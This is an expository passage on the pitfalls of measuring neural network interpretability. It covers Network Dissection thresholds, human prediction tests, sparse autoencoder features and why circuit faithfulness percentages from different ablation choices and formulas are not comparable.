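The score, intersection over union, is the number of pixels in both masks divided by the number in at least one. Suppose a unit marks 1,000 pixels, all of them on dogs, and the dog labels cover 5,000 pixels. The overlap is 1,000, the union is 5,000, and the score is 0.2. The score is 1 only if the two masks match exactly.

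Bau and colleagues called a unit a detector for a concept if its score for that concept exceeded 0.04. If a unit passed for several concepts, they kept only the one with the highest score. They rated each layer by counting the different concepts that had at least one detector, so five dog detectors would add only one to the count of "unique detectors".

The threshold of 0.04 is low, since two masks of equal size reach it when only about 8% of each overlaps the other. But it can be too high for a very common concept, because a unit marks so few pixels. If a concept filled 20% of the pixels and a unit marked 0.5% of all pixels, entirely within the concept, the score would be only 0.025.

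With this rule, Bau and colleagues could rank networks by the number of unique detectors in their last convolutional layer. ResNet had the most, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet, and networks trained to recognise places had more detectors than those trained on ImageNet. Retraining the same network from different random starting weights gave similar counts. This ranking is much closer to the ImageNet table than anything judging by eye could provide.

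They also had people check the program's labels. Raters looked at the 15 photographs that most activated an AlexNet unit, with the active regions highlighted, and decided whether a phrase described most of them. In the fifth and last convolutional layer, they accepted 71% of the program's labels and 91% of labels that people had written. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%. These figures cover only the units that people had already found interpretable, 194 of 256 in the fifth layer and 57 of 96 in the first.

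Another experiment tested a claim by Szegedy and colleagues (2013) that single neurons are no more meaningful than random mixtures of neurons. Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the 256 values in AlexNet's fifth layer, so that each new "unit" was a mixture of the old ones. The network's outputs stay exactly the same if its next step undoes the rotation, but the number of unique detectors fell by 80%. The original units seem to line up with human concepts, at least in AlexNet.

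In BERT, unlike in AlexNet, random mixtures of neurons looked as meaningful as single neurons. But the AlexNet result was based on overlapping pixels, and the BERT result on readers' impressions. Neurons may be special in image networks and not in BERT, or readers might find patterns in AlexNet's random mixtures too. Using the same test on both networks would have settled this.

### Why the counts do not carry over

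A count of interpretable units depends on the threshold. Take an invented network A whose three neurons have best scores of 0.03, 0.05 and 0.12. At a threshold of 0.04, two of the three are interpretable, and at 0.10 only one is. The ranking of two networks can change as well:

| Invented network | Best score of each neuron | Interpretable at 0.04 | Interpretable at 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.03, 0.05, 0.12 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
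| B | 0.05, 0.06, 0.07 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Bau and colleagues report that changing the threshold altered the counts for their networks but left the networks' ranking stable. That is good evidence for those networks, but it doesn't help a reader compare the counts with those from a later paper that used a different threshold.

The concept set matters even more. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, ran Network Dissection twice on the same network, a ResNet18 trained to recognise places. They used two collections that are both part of Broden, ADE20k and Pascal. Of 123 neurons, 60 received very different labels. The scores for four of them show how the count can change too:

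| Neuron | Best match in ADE20k | Best match in Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | plant, 0.082 | potted plant, 0.194 |
| 239 | pool table, 0.069 | horse, 0.171 |
| 257 | tent, 0.042 | bus, 0.279 |
| 446 | pool table, 0.193 | TV, 0.086 |

Ramaswamy and colleagues list ten neurons as examples, including these four. At the 0.04 threshold, all ten count as interpretable with either collection. At 0.10, with the same formula, one counts as interpretable with ADE20k and nine do with Pascal. The researchers picked these neurons as illustrations, so the proportions are weak evidence about the whole network.

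The concept set also favours some layers over others. Bau and colleagues found that colours and textures dominate AlexNet's early layers, while object and part detectors appear mostly in the fifth. Broden has 584 object labels but only 47 textures and 11 colours. A low count in an early layer may therefore mean that its units are hard to understand or that Broden has no labels for the patterns they respond to. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a unit matching a clear concept will score badly if Broden lacks that concept.

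Layer size also affects the count. Widening AlexNet's fifth layer from 256 units to 768, and adjusting the layers after it, hardly changed accuracy but produced many more detectors. Increasing the width to 1,024 and then 2,048 units did not add many new concepts. The wide network scores well on the number of unique concepts but badly on the number per unit.

None of this is easy to apply to language models. Network Dissection needs a collection in which people have already labelled every relevant concept, and text has no pixels to label. The patterns that the BERT judges wrote down include "flirtation", "school districts" and "Windows 8", which few people would have thought to list in advance. In 2023 OpenAI researchers tried a different approach, in which a language model described a neuron and then predicted the neuron's values from that description.

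### Neurons with several meanings

Some neurons respond to unrelated things, like the one for both cats and cars. Suppose such a neuron marks 1,000 pixels, half on cats and half on cars, and the labels for each concept cover 5,000 pixels. Its score for "cat" is the 500 pixels both marked and labeled, divided by the 5,500 that are either marked or labeled, or 0.09. Its score for "car" is the same. At Bau and colleagues' threshold, the neuron counts as a detector for one of the two, although half of what it marks is something else. If the threshold were 0.10, it would count as uninterpretable, even though "cats and cars" describes it completely.

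Neurons with several meanings don't seem to explain much of the disagreement between ADE20k and Pascal. Ramaswamy and colleagues checked whether neurons that the two collections labelled differently, such as one labelled "pool table" by one and "horse" by the other, responded to both concepts. The score for the other collection's concept was usually below 0.04. Counting is still a problem because such a neuron has no single right label.

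A common explanation is superposition. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes how a network may represent more features than it has neurons by encoding each feature as a direction, a particular mixture of many neurons' values. A single neuron then takes part in many features. If that is right, neurons were the wrong thing to count, and even a perfect rule for labelling them would not measure how much of the network people understood.

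Researchers already had some reason to doubt that the neurons people can name are the ones that matter most. Leavitt and Morcos review experiments in which researchers deleted neurons and measured the damage. In image networks, Morcos and colleagues found that neurons responding selectively to one category were no more important than neurons with no obvious meaning, but in language models, Dalvi and colleagues found that deleting selective neurons did more harm. Another group deleted a well-known "sentiment neuron" and found that the network could still detect sentiment almost as well. Leavitt and Morcos also trained image networks with a penalty on selective neurons, and these worked about as well as networks trained without it, and sometimes better. Deletion is an imperfect test because the rest of the network was trained with the neuron present, but together these results suggest that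 a count of nameable neurons is a weak measure of how well anyone understands the network.

Researchers responded by looking for features instead of neurons. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) reports that some directions in a layer are easier to interpret than any of its single neurons. The most popular tool for finding such directions is the sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that researchers train on the values in one layer:

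$$x \approx b + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here x is the list of values in the layer, b is a constant list, each d_i is a learned direction, and f_i(x) is the strength of feature i. The number of features, m, is usually much larger than the number of neurons, and training pushes most of the strengths to zero for any given input. Researchers hope that each feature has a single meaning. Language model researchers took up the method first, and *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applied it to image models.

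The denominator changes again here, because a layer has a fixed number of neurons but the researcher chooses the number of features, m. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx et al., 2026) uses ten features per neuron, which gives 7,680 features for a layer with 768 neurons. If someone can name 3,000 of those, the share is 39%. With a dictionary twice as large and the same 3,000 named features, it is about 20%. Benchmarks for sparse autoencoders came later. A clear set of top examples also does not show whether a feature affects the model's output, and the aircraft study stresses that researchers have to change the feature and observe what happens.

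### One human test for nine models

Zimmermann and colleagues measured whether people could predict a neuron's response, which required no concept list. They applied the same test to nine image models, ranging in size from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million ImageNet photographs and others on 400 million images from the web.

Crowd workers saw nine images that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly. They then saw two new photographs and had to choose which one activated the unit more. A unit's interpretability score is simply the share of correct answers:

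$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{correct choices}}{\text{all choices}}$$

Guessing gives a score of 0.5. The example images were real photographs in one version of the test and feature visualizations in the other. The researchers drew 767 units at random from many layers, and about 30 people judged each one. They collected more than 130,000 answers, of which 76,000 passed their quality checks.

With real photographs as examples, people chose correctly about 80% of the time for every model. None of the newer models did better than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old, and ConvNeXt and the vision transformer (ViT) did worse. The nine models' ImageNet accuracy ranged from about 60% to 85%, but the more accurate models were not more interpretable. For every model, feature visualizations helped people less than real photographs did.

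The 80% is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers made the test as easy as possible by using the two new photographs that activated the unit most and least in all of ImageNet. For two of the models, they repeated the test with slightly less extreme photographs, starting at the 99th percentile. Scores dropped sharply, and with generated images as examples they fell almost to chance. A score from this test is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how extreme the photographs were, just as an overlap count is without its threshold.

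Of all the neuron studies up to then, this one came closest to the ImageNet contest, because it applied one rule to many models and its score had a plain meaning. But it relied on human judges, and Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would take more than 200,000 answers and about $25,000. They published their data so others could build a cheaper automatic test, and a 2024 follow-up by Zimmermann and others replaced the human judges with a program that measures how similar two images look.

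Colin and colleagues found a problem with the human test. A person can pick the right photograph by working out what the neuron does not respond to. To check this, they kept the weakly activating examples but replaced the strongly activating ones with photographs from the middle of the ranking, which carry almost no information about the neuron. If people could not use this strategy, they should then have scored 50%.

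| Model | Score in the 2023 study | Score with uninformative examples | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 83% | 60.0% | 23 points |
| ViT-B/32 | 80% | 53.6% | about 26 points |

ResNet-50 was ahead in 2023, but it falls behind when each model's baseline is subtracted from its score. This subtraction assumes that elimination helps people as much when the good examples are present as when they are missing, which nobody has shown. Even so, a three-point difference between two models can't mean much when their baselines differ by more than six points.

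Their own test asks people to study a feature from a sparse autoencoder and then either click on the part of a new photograph where they expect it to be active or describe it in their own words, instead of choosing between two photographs. The study collected 13,400 answers from 377 people about six vision transformers. On the clicking test, an older-style model trained on labelled photographs scored 86, and four newer general-purpose models of about the same size scored between 71 and 80. Interpretability again did not rise with performance, although six models are too few to rule out a relationship. People were most confident about the features of DINOv2, which came last on the clicking test.

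To mark a click as right or wrong, Colin and colleagues used a saliency map from RISE to show where the feature was active. They checked the results with a different saliency method and found broadly the same order. Their scores still can't extend the 2023 results. ResNet-50's 83% is the share of correct choices about neurons from many layers, while the best transformer's 86 reflects how close people's clicks came to the bright parts of a saliency map, for learned features from a single layer.

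## Circuit studies: percentages computed in different ways

A label such as "tent" describes what activates a neuron, but not what the network does with that activation. Circuit studies investigate this later step. Researchers pick one behaviour, look for the components that produce it, and then disable the rest of the network to test whether those components are sufficient. They usually report the result as a percentage of the full model's performance. A circuit that scores 89.5% in one paper isn't necessarily a better explanation than one that scores 87% in another, because the researchers calculated the two percentages differently and disabled parts of their models in different ways.

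### The indirect object circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes the language model circuit that researchers have studied most. The circuit is in GPT-2 small, the smallest version of a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The model has 12 layers. Each contains 12 attention heads, which copy information from earlier words to later ones, and one multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a block of neurons that processes each word separately.

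The behaviour is completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the indirect object, rather than "John", the subject. Wang and colleagues generated such sentences from 15 templates filled with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of these sentences, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The logit difference between the two names averaged 3.56, and a gap of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

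They also needed sentences that look the same but lack the information the behaviour depends on. These used the same templates with three unrelated names, so they were still grammatical but no name was the right answer. For example, Gary and Nora might go to the store, and Naomi might give the drink.

Wang and colleagues found the important heads with a method they called path patching. They ran the model on an altered sentence and stored the values that one head produced. Then they ran it on the normal sentence, substituted the stored values only where that head feeds directly into the output, and measured how far the logit difference fell. They repeated this for every head and found a few late ones with large effects. Three "name movers" attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output, while two other heads lower the right name's score. Working backwards, they found four heads that steer the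 name movers away from "John", which depend on heads that detect that "John" has already appeared. The circuit lists the names, drops the repeated one and outputs the one that is left.

When the researchers disabled all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. They added eight of these backup heads, which they had nearly missed, bringing the circuit to 26 heads.

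For the final test, they replaced the value of every head outside the circuit with its average over altered sentences from the same template. This average keeps whatever those sentences have in common, such as the fact that a name belongs at the end, but erases which name it is and whether one was repeated. They rejected zeros as replacements because later components may rely on a head's usual value, and because zeros gave noisy results. Writing C for the circuit and M for the full model, the score is:

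$$F(C) = \mathbb{E}\big[\text{logit}_C(\text{right name}) - \text{logit}_C(\text{wrong name})\big], \qquad \text{logit difference recovered} = \frac{F(C)}{F(M)} \times 100\%$$

E is the average over sentences. The full model's F was 3.56 and the circuit's was 0.46 lower, at about 3.10, or 87% of the full model's.

The result for the 26 heads also depended on the MLPs, all of which Wang and colleagues left running. When they disabled every MLP after the first layer, the model could not do the task. A study that counted the MLPs as outside the circuit would have reported a very different percentage.

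A higher percentage also did not mean a better account. Wang and colleagues tried a simpler circuit, without the backup heads and the two heads that work against the right answer. Its logit difference came within 0.1 of the full model's, recovering about 97% of it. This was a higher score than the 26-head circuit's, although the simpler circuit omits heads that the researchers had shown to play a part. They therefore added a test of completeness, in which they disabled the same heads in the circuit and in the full model and checked whether the two still behaved alike. The 26-head circuit did better than the simpler one when they disabled random sets of heads or whole groups. When they searched for the most damaging set, both circuits diverged from the model, the larger one by as much as 3.09, compared with the model's original logit difference of 3.56.

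### Six choices behind one percentage

Such a score may partly reflect the test rather than the circuit. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists six choices that researchers make, knowingly or not, whenever they test a circuit by ablation. In the table, a token is a word or a piece of a word.

| Choice | Options | Wang and colleagues' test |
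|---|---|---|
| Granularity | Whole layers, heads and MLPs, neurons, learned features | Heads |
| Component | A part's whole output (node), one connection between two parts (edge), a full route from input to output (branch) | Nodes |
| Replacement value | Zero, an average, the value from another input, random noise | Average |
| Token positions | Every position, or only those that the circuit leaves out | Only those left out |
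| Direction | Damage a normal run, or repair an altered one | Damage |
| Set | The circuit, or everything else | Everything else |

Some of these choices change what information can pass through the model. If a researcher replaces a head's whole output, every later component receives the replacement, whereas a replacement on one edge goes only to the component at its other end. The direction of the test also matters. In a damage test, normal information can reach the output only through the circuit. In a repair test, the researcher runs an altered sentence and restores the circuit's normal values, which can then also travel along connections outside the circuit.

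Miller and colleagues recorded these choices for seven earlier studies. One was the indirect object study. Another, *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023), examined how GPT-2 small picks a later year. A third, *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023), presented a program that searches for circuits. The other four were by Vig and colleagues on gender bias, Meng and colleagues on factual recall, Heimersheim and Janiak on completing Python documentation, and Nanda and colleagues on which sport an athlete plays. The table shows the choices each study made when testing its findings. Some studies made different choices while searching.

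| Study | Granularity | Component | Replacement value from | Positions | Direction and set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender bias (2020) | Heads, neurons | Nodes | Normal input | All | Repair the circuit |
| Factual recall (2022) | Layers | Nodes | Normal input | Specific | Repair the circuit |
| Indirect objects (2022) | Heads | Nodes | Average | Specific | Damage the rest |
| Automated search (2023) | Heads, MLPs | Edges | Altered input | All | Damage the rest |
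| Python documentation (2023) | Heads | Nodes | Normal input | All | Repair the circuit |
| Greater-than (2023) | Heads, MLPs | Paths | Altered input | All | Damage the rest |
| Athletes' sports (2023) | Heads, MLPs | Paths | Altered input | Specific | Damage the rest |

No two rows of the table are the same. The entry for the Python documentation test is open to dispute, since Miller and colleagues describe the test in their own appendix as damaging everything outside the circuit. Even with that description, the row would match no other.

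To test whether the choices matter, they recomputed the logit difference recovered for the indirect object circuit, keeping the circuit exactly as Wang and colleagues had defined it.

| Change to the test | Effect on the circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Replace edges instead of nodes | Much higher |
| Use values from altered sentences instead of averages | Lower (for edges, the difference was not statistically significant) |
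| Ablate at every position instead of the specified ones | Lower |
| Average over more altered sentences | Higher |
| Use only sentences that mention the right name second | Higher |

Depending on the combination, the circuit's score ranged from below 0% to above 100%. A negative score means the circuit favors "John", and a score above 100% means it favors "Mary" more strongly than the full model does. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as a set of connections at particular positions, so the most natural test replaces connections position by position. That test gave a median score well over 100%. Miller and colleagues think that Wang and colleagues would have trusted the circuit less, and might have chosen different connections, if they had seen other results.

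The circuit for athletes' sports shows why the replacement value has such an effect. The model has to name one of three sports. If a researcher disables the whole model by inserting averages, it gets about a third of the answers right by guessing. If the inserted values come from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, the model names that other sport and gets every answer wrong. A useless circuit therefore scores about 33% with averages and 0% with altered prompts. Nanda and colleagues were only trying to locate where the model recalls an athlete's sport, so their circuit's low score with altered prompts does not refute them.

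None of these tests is simply wrong. If the heads outside an indirect object circuit are replaced with zeros, the circuit has to detect that the sentence needs a name and then pick the right one. If they are replaced with their averages, they still supply the information that a name is needed, and the circuit only has to pick it. Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation is part of the task. This holds even for small models compiled from a known program, where the "true" circuit changes with the ablation. The seven studies in their table had in effect tested their circuits on seven different tasks.

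### Averages of ratios and ratios of averages

Two groups could agree on all six choices and still report different percentages, because the formula has to combine many prompts into one number. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences first and then divided:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[\text{circuit's logit difference}]}{\mathbb{E}[\text{model's logit difference}]} \times 100\%$$

Someone else might compute a percentage for each prompt and then average the percentages:

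$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\text{circuit's logit difference}}{\text{model's logit difference}}\right] \times 100\%$$

An invented example with two prompts shows how far apart the results can be.

| | Full model | Circuit | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| Prompt 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 150% |
| Average | 2.5 | 2.25 | |

The ratio of averages is 2.25 / 2.5, or 90%. The average of ratios is (75% + 150%) / 2, or 112.5%. A paper using the first method would report that the circuit falls a little short of the model, and a paper using the second would report that it exceeds the model.

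The average of ratios gives great weight to prompts on which the full model has almost no preference. If the model's logit difference on a prompt is 0.01 and the circuit's is 1, the ratio for that prompt is 10,000%. Miller and colleagues found outliers in the tens of thousands of percent for the indirect object circuit, and the average of ratios was substantially higher than the ratio of averages.

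The ratio of averages is steadier, but it hides errors that cancel out. Suppose the circuit in the example had scored 3 and 2 instead of 3 and 1.5. The averages would match exactly, giving a score of 100%, although the circuit was off by a full point on both prompts. Miller and colleagues found a similar problem in a real circuit. The middle half of the individual scores for the indirect object circuit could span about 50 percentage points, so the circuit matches the model on average but not on many single sentences. They recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average.

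### Scores other than logit difference

Conmy and colleagues describe a workflow that most circuit studies had followed. Researchers choose a behaviour, a set of prompts and a score, decide how finely to divide the model, and then use patching to remove as many parts as they can. Each study chooses its own score at the start, to suit the behaviour it examines.

For the greater-than study, Hanna and colleagues gave GPT-2 small prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". A sensible continuation is any two-digit number above 32. Since there are many right answers, a gap between two words would not do, so they defined two scores from the probability p_y that the model gives to each ending y, where YY is the starting year's last two digits:

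$$\text{probability difference} = \sum_{y > YY} p_y - \sum_{y \le YY} p_y$$

$$\text{cutoff sharpness} = p_{YY+1} - p_{YY-1}$$

Probability difference is the total probability of valid years minus that of invalid ones. Cutoff sharpness measures how abruptly the probability rises just after the starting year, which guards against a model that always answers "99". The full model scored 81.7% on probability difference. To test the circuit, the researchers ran the rest of the model on prompts whose starting year ended in 01. The circuit scored 72.7%, which they report as 89.5% of the original. On cutoff sharpness, the same circuit exceeded the full model, scoring 8% against 6.0%, or about 133% of the original.

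This 89.5% and the indirect object circuit's 87% were computed in very different ways. The 89.5% is a ratio of probabilities summed over dozens of possible years, while the 87% is a ratio of gaps between two names' scores. The greater-than test also fed altered input to the MLPs outside the circuit, whereas Wang and colleagues did not intervene on any MLPs.

In their work on Python documentation, Heimersheim and Janiak measured top-1 accuracy, the share of prompts on which the circuit gives the right next word its highest score. This measure ignores confidence, so a circuit that scores the right word barely above the next-best one does as well as a circuit that gives it nearly all the probability.

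Conmy and colleagues preferred a score that would work for almost any behaviour, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the full model's predictions and the circuit's:

$$D_{KL}(M \,\|\, C) = \sum_w p_M(w) \log \frac{p_M(w)}{p_C(w)}$$

The sum runs over every possible next word w, and the researchers average the result over prompts. The KL divergence is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical and has no upper limit, so lower is better. Their program, ACDC, starts at the model's output and works backwards, deleting each connection whose removal raises the KL divergence by less than a chosen threshold. On the greater-than task it kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. But ACDC's performance depended on which score it optimised. It did well on the Python documentation task with that task's own score, while on the indirect object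 task it did worse with logit difference than with KL divergence.

KL divergence and logit difference can give different results for the same circuit. Suppose ablation lowers the logits of "Mary" and "John" by equal amounts. The logit difference is unchanged, so the circuit recovers 100% of it, but the KL divergence rises because some probability has moved from the two names to other words. That counts as a fault only if the circuit was supposed to explain why the model names anyone at all.

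A raw KL value is also hard to read, since nobody knows offhand whether 0.3 is good. Even after the MIB benchmark of 2025 had standardised one way of scoring circuits, Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, used a scale of his own choosing:

$$f = 1 - \frac{D_{KL}}{D_{KL}^{\text{cut}}}$$

The denominator is the divergence with every connection cut, so a perfect circuit scores 1 and an empty one scores 0. A score of 0.87 on this scale would not mean the same thing as Wang and colleagues' 87%, although the score resembles a percentage of performance recovered.

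Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research proposed in 2022, tests more than a list of components, because the researcher also has to state what each component does. Suppose the claim is that some component detects whether a number is even. The researcher replaces its value with the value it takes on a different even number. If the claim is right, the model's output should hardly change. The full method does this for many components at once, along every separate route from input to output, and the number of routes grows exponentially with the number of layers, so it is often impractical. Its users usually report the loss recovered, where the loss L is the average prediction error that training reduces:

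$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{baseline}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{baseline}} - L_{\text{model}}} \times 100\%$$

The baseline is a version of the model in which the behaviour no longer works. If the full model's loss is 2.0, the scrubbed model's 2.5 and the baseline's 4.0, the hypothesis recovers 75% of the loss. If the baseline's loss were 3.0 instead, the same hypothesis would recover only 50%.

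### Advice on patching

In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) looked for better shared practices for activation patching, the technique behind most circuit searches. A researcher runs a model on a normal prompt ("The Eiffel Tower is in") and stores its internal values, then runs it on an altered prompt ("The Colosseum is in"). The researcher then runs the altered prompt again with one component's value replaced by the stored one. If the model now answers "Paris", that component probably carries the relevant information.

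Researchers commonly alter the prompt either by swapping in a similar word, as with the Colosseum, or by adding random noise to the numbers that represent the key words. Meng and colleagues had used noise on GPT-2 XL, a larger relative of GPT-2 small, and concluded that its early-middle MLP layers handle factual recall. When Zhang and Nanda repeated the experiment both ways, the effect had a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but the peak was hardly visible with swapped words. Across several versions of the experiment, the peak was two to five times higher with noise. On the indirect object task, the two methods picked out different sets of heads, and noise made one head that helps the model appear to harm it. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise pushes the model into states that never arose in training, though they call their evidence tentative.

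They also found a flaw in using the probability of the right answer as the score. After the researchers swapped a name, the right name's average probability was only 0.03. Probability cannot go below zero, so restoring a harmful head could lower it by 0.03 at most. Their cutoff for detecting a harmful head was a drop of about 0.027, so a head had to remove nearly all of the remaining probability to be detected. One of the two heads that Wang and colleagues had found working against the right answer was missed using probability but detected using logit difference, which has no such floor.

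Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping words wherever possible and using logit difference instead of probability, though they consider KL divergence reasonable too. They advise restoring one layer at a time before trying several together, because restoring a group tends to exaggerate a weak effect. They also recommend trying alterations to different words. They missed most of the name movers when they altered only the second "John", but almost every method found all three when they altered "Mary" and the first "John".

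This is good advice for someone searching for a circuit, but it cannot make published scores comparable. Two groups that both follow the tip about different words may well settle on different ones. Zhang and Nanda's own score also differs from the one behind the 87%, because it subtracts the logit difference LD on the altered prompt:

$$\frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{altered}}}{LD_{\text{normal}} - LD_{\text{altered}}}$$

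Wang and colleagues' figures were 3.56 for the model and 3.10 for the circuit. If a prompt with the names swapped gave −3.56, the circuit's score measured from that baseline would be 6.66 / 7.12, or about 94%, with no change to the circuit. A year later, Miller and colleagues declined to prescribe one ablation method and instead asked researchers to describe exactly what they had done.

### When the score prefers the worse circuit

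If everyone used the same ablation and the same formula, the scores would at least rank circuits on one scale. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether such a ranking can be trusted.

They ran four automatic search methods on four behaviours with published circuits: indirect objects, greater-than, Python documentation, and predicting the letters of an acronym. The methods were ACDC; EAP, which estimates each connection's effect from derivatives; EAP-IG, which adds up derivatives along a path, as Integrated Gradients does for images; and Edge-SP, which learns through training which connections to keep. They ran each method 30 times per behaviour and made its circuits the same size as the published one, so that no circuit could score better just by being larger. Then they compared pairs of different circuits that the same method had found for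 the same behaviour.

Each circuit received two scores, computed on separate sets of 100 prompts. The faithfulness score was the KL divergence from the full model when values from other prompts replaced everything outside the circuit. The behavioural score was the share of unseen prompts on which the circuit gave the same answer as the full model, even if that answer was wrong. For the greater-than task, it was the share on which the circuit chose a later year. Geng and colleagues call a pair of circuits misranked when the one with the better behavioural score has the worse faithfulness score.

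| Search method | Misranked, values from other prompts | Misranked, averages | Misranked, zeros | Average behavioural loss, values from other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% | 1.8 points |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% | 1.1 points |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% | 0.9 points |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% | 2.0 points |

With values from other prompts, the standard procedure, the score ranked the behaviourally worse circuit higher in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs. The last column gives the average difference in behaviour between the circuits in those misranked pairs, where one point is one prompt in a hundred. The differences are small, so many of the misranked pairs must be circuits of nearly equal quality. They can be much larger when values are replaced with zeros, as in the misranked Edge-SP pairs, which differed by almost 12 points on average. In a separate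 experiment, Geng and colleagues made candidates by randomly exchanging parts of the published circuits. On the greater-than task, the score misranked 53.4% of those pairs when values were replaced with zeros, with an average difference of about 26 points, and 4.4% when the values came from other prompts.

Some disagreement is expected, because KL compares the probabilities of all possible words while the behavioural measure depends only on the top answer. If two words are nearly tied, a tiny shift can change the answer. The behavioural measure is also imperfect, since Geng and colleagues had to replace everything outside the circuit to compute it too. They also acknowledge that a circuit can give the same answers as the model by a different mechanism. They found that the score often disagrees with a reasonable check on behaviour, which is a weaker result than showing that it favours false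 explanations.

Another formula would not have helped much. Across the four methods, KL misranked 18.0% of pairs, logit difference 16.4% and probability difference 17.6%.

Geng and colleagues blame what they call context distortion. A circuit's components normally receive signals from the rest of the model, and replacing those signals gives them unfamiliar inputs. A circuit may then score well because it copes with the replacements. Hooker and colleagues had found the same problem with damaged photographs. To test this, Geng and colleagues selected 100 misranked pairs and restored some of the original signals outside the circuits. In 96 of the pairs, the behaviourally better circuit then scored higher. They tried up to 50 combinations of signals for each pair, so a few of these reversals may be luck, although each had to hold on a second set of prompts.

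## Why there was no answer key to score against

No one has a list of the connections GPT-2 small really uses to complete "John gave a drink to". With such a list, a program could count the errors in each proposed circuit, much as the ImageNet server compared guesses with labels, and nobody would need a faithfulness score. Image labels can be written in advance because a person can look at a photograph and write "strawberry" before any network has seen it. Nobody writes down a network's mechanism. Training rewards the right outputs regardless of how the network produces them.

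The outputs can't settle the question either, because different procedures can produce the same ones. For example, the logical function XOR gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs, A and B, is 1. One procedure checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another checks whether only A is 1, then whether only B is 1, and gives 1 if either is true.

| A, B | At least one on? | Both on? | Recipe 1 | A without B? | B without A? | Recipe 2 |
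|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | no | no | 0 | no | no | 0 |
| 0, 1 | yes | no | 1 | no | yes | 1 |
| 1, 0 | yes | no | 1 | yes | no | 1 |
| 1, 1 | yes | yes | 0 | no | no | 0 |

The two recipes agree on every input, so anyone who wants to know which one a network uses has to look inside it.

### Benchmarks without a ground truth

Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, argue that the missing answer key undermines most benchmarks of explanations. (XAI, or explainable AI, is another name for much of the same field.) A benchmark needs a standard that everyone accepts, which labels provide in image recognition. Explanations have no such labels, so researchers choose a formal property, such as how fast a network's probability falls as pixels are deleted, and judge explanations by it. Other researchers have no reason to accept that property and may have designed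 their methods for something else. Those who chose it have often optimised their own method for it, so their method wins and the benchmark becomes what Freiesleben and König call "advertisement space".

They see two options. Researchers could judge explanations qualitatively, without benchmarks, or they could define a benchmark by the purpose of the explanation and measure how well it serves that purpose. Suppose a bank's program rejects someone's loan application. If the applicant wants to know what to change before applying again, an explanation that mentions age is useless, because they can't change their age. If the applicant suspects discrimination, age may be the most important thing to mention. Benchmarks for these two purposes would each have a standard to score against, but they would give the same explanation different scores.

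Defining the purpose of an explanation does not fully replace the answer key. Jacovi and Goldberg imagined a highlighter that helped its users do better at their task, although its highlights had nothing to do with how the network produced its output. It would score well on a benchmark of usefulness.

Tests without a ground truth can still be useful, so the argument also goes a little too far if it means they are worthless. Randomization tests for saliency maps need no answer key, and they exposed faults in Guided Backpropagation, though they could not rank the methods that passed. Freiesleben and König deliberately name no offending papers, so their readers can't judge how common the practice is. In some saliency papers, though, the preferred score does favour the paper's own method.

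### People as the answer key

Researchers without a ground truth have often used human judgement instead. The pointing game does this with its hand-drawn boxes, so it marks a correct map wrong whenever the network relies on something outside the box. Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, point out that such a score mixes up whether the map shows what the network relied on with whether the network relied on the object. The boxes are therefore the wrong answer key when a network relies on the wrong part of the image, which is one of the problems people want saliency maps to catch.

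Freiesleben and König describe the same mistake as confusing explanations, which give the actual reasons for a decision, with justifications, which give good reasons for it. They accept human studies that measure whether an explanation helps people with a particular task, but they consider what counts as an explanation to be a conceptual question that such studies can't answer.

Circuit research had a similar problem because search programs were scored against circuits that people had found by hand, a practice *InterpBench* objects to. A program that found a connection those people had missed would lose points for it. *Unboxing the Black Box*, a 2025 review of the field, still reports that results depend on human interpretation because researchers have no unified way to evaluate them.

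### Agreement with the network

Researchers can test an explanation against the network's own behaviour by changing something inside the network and checking whether the explanation predicts the result. This standard looks more objective, but the scores depend heavily on the details of the change, as the last section showed. Even if everyone agreed on those details, several incompatible explanations might all get a perfect score.

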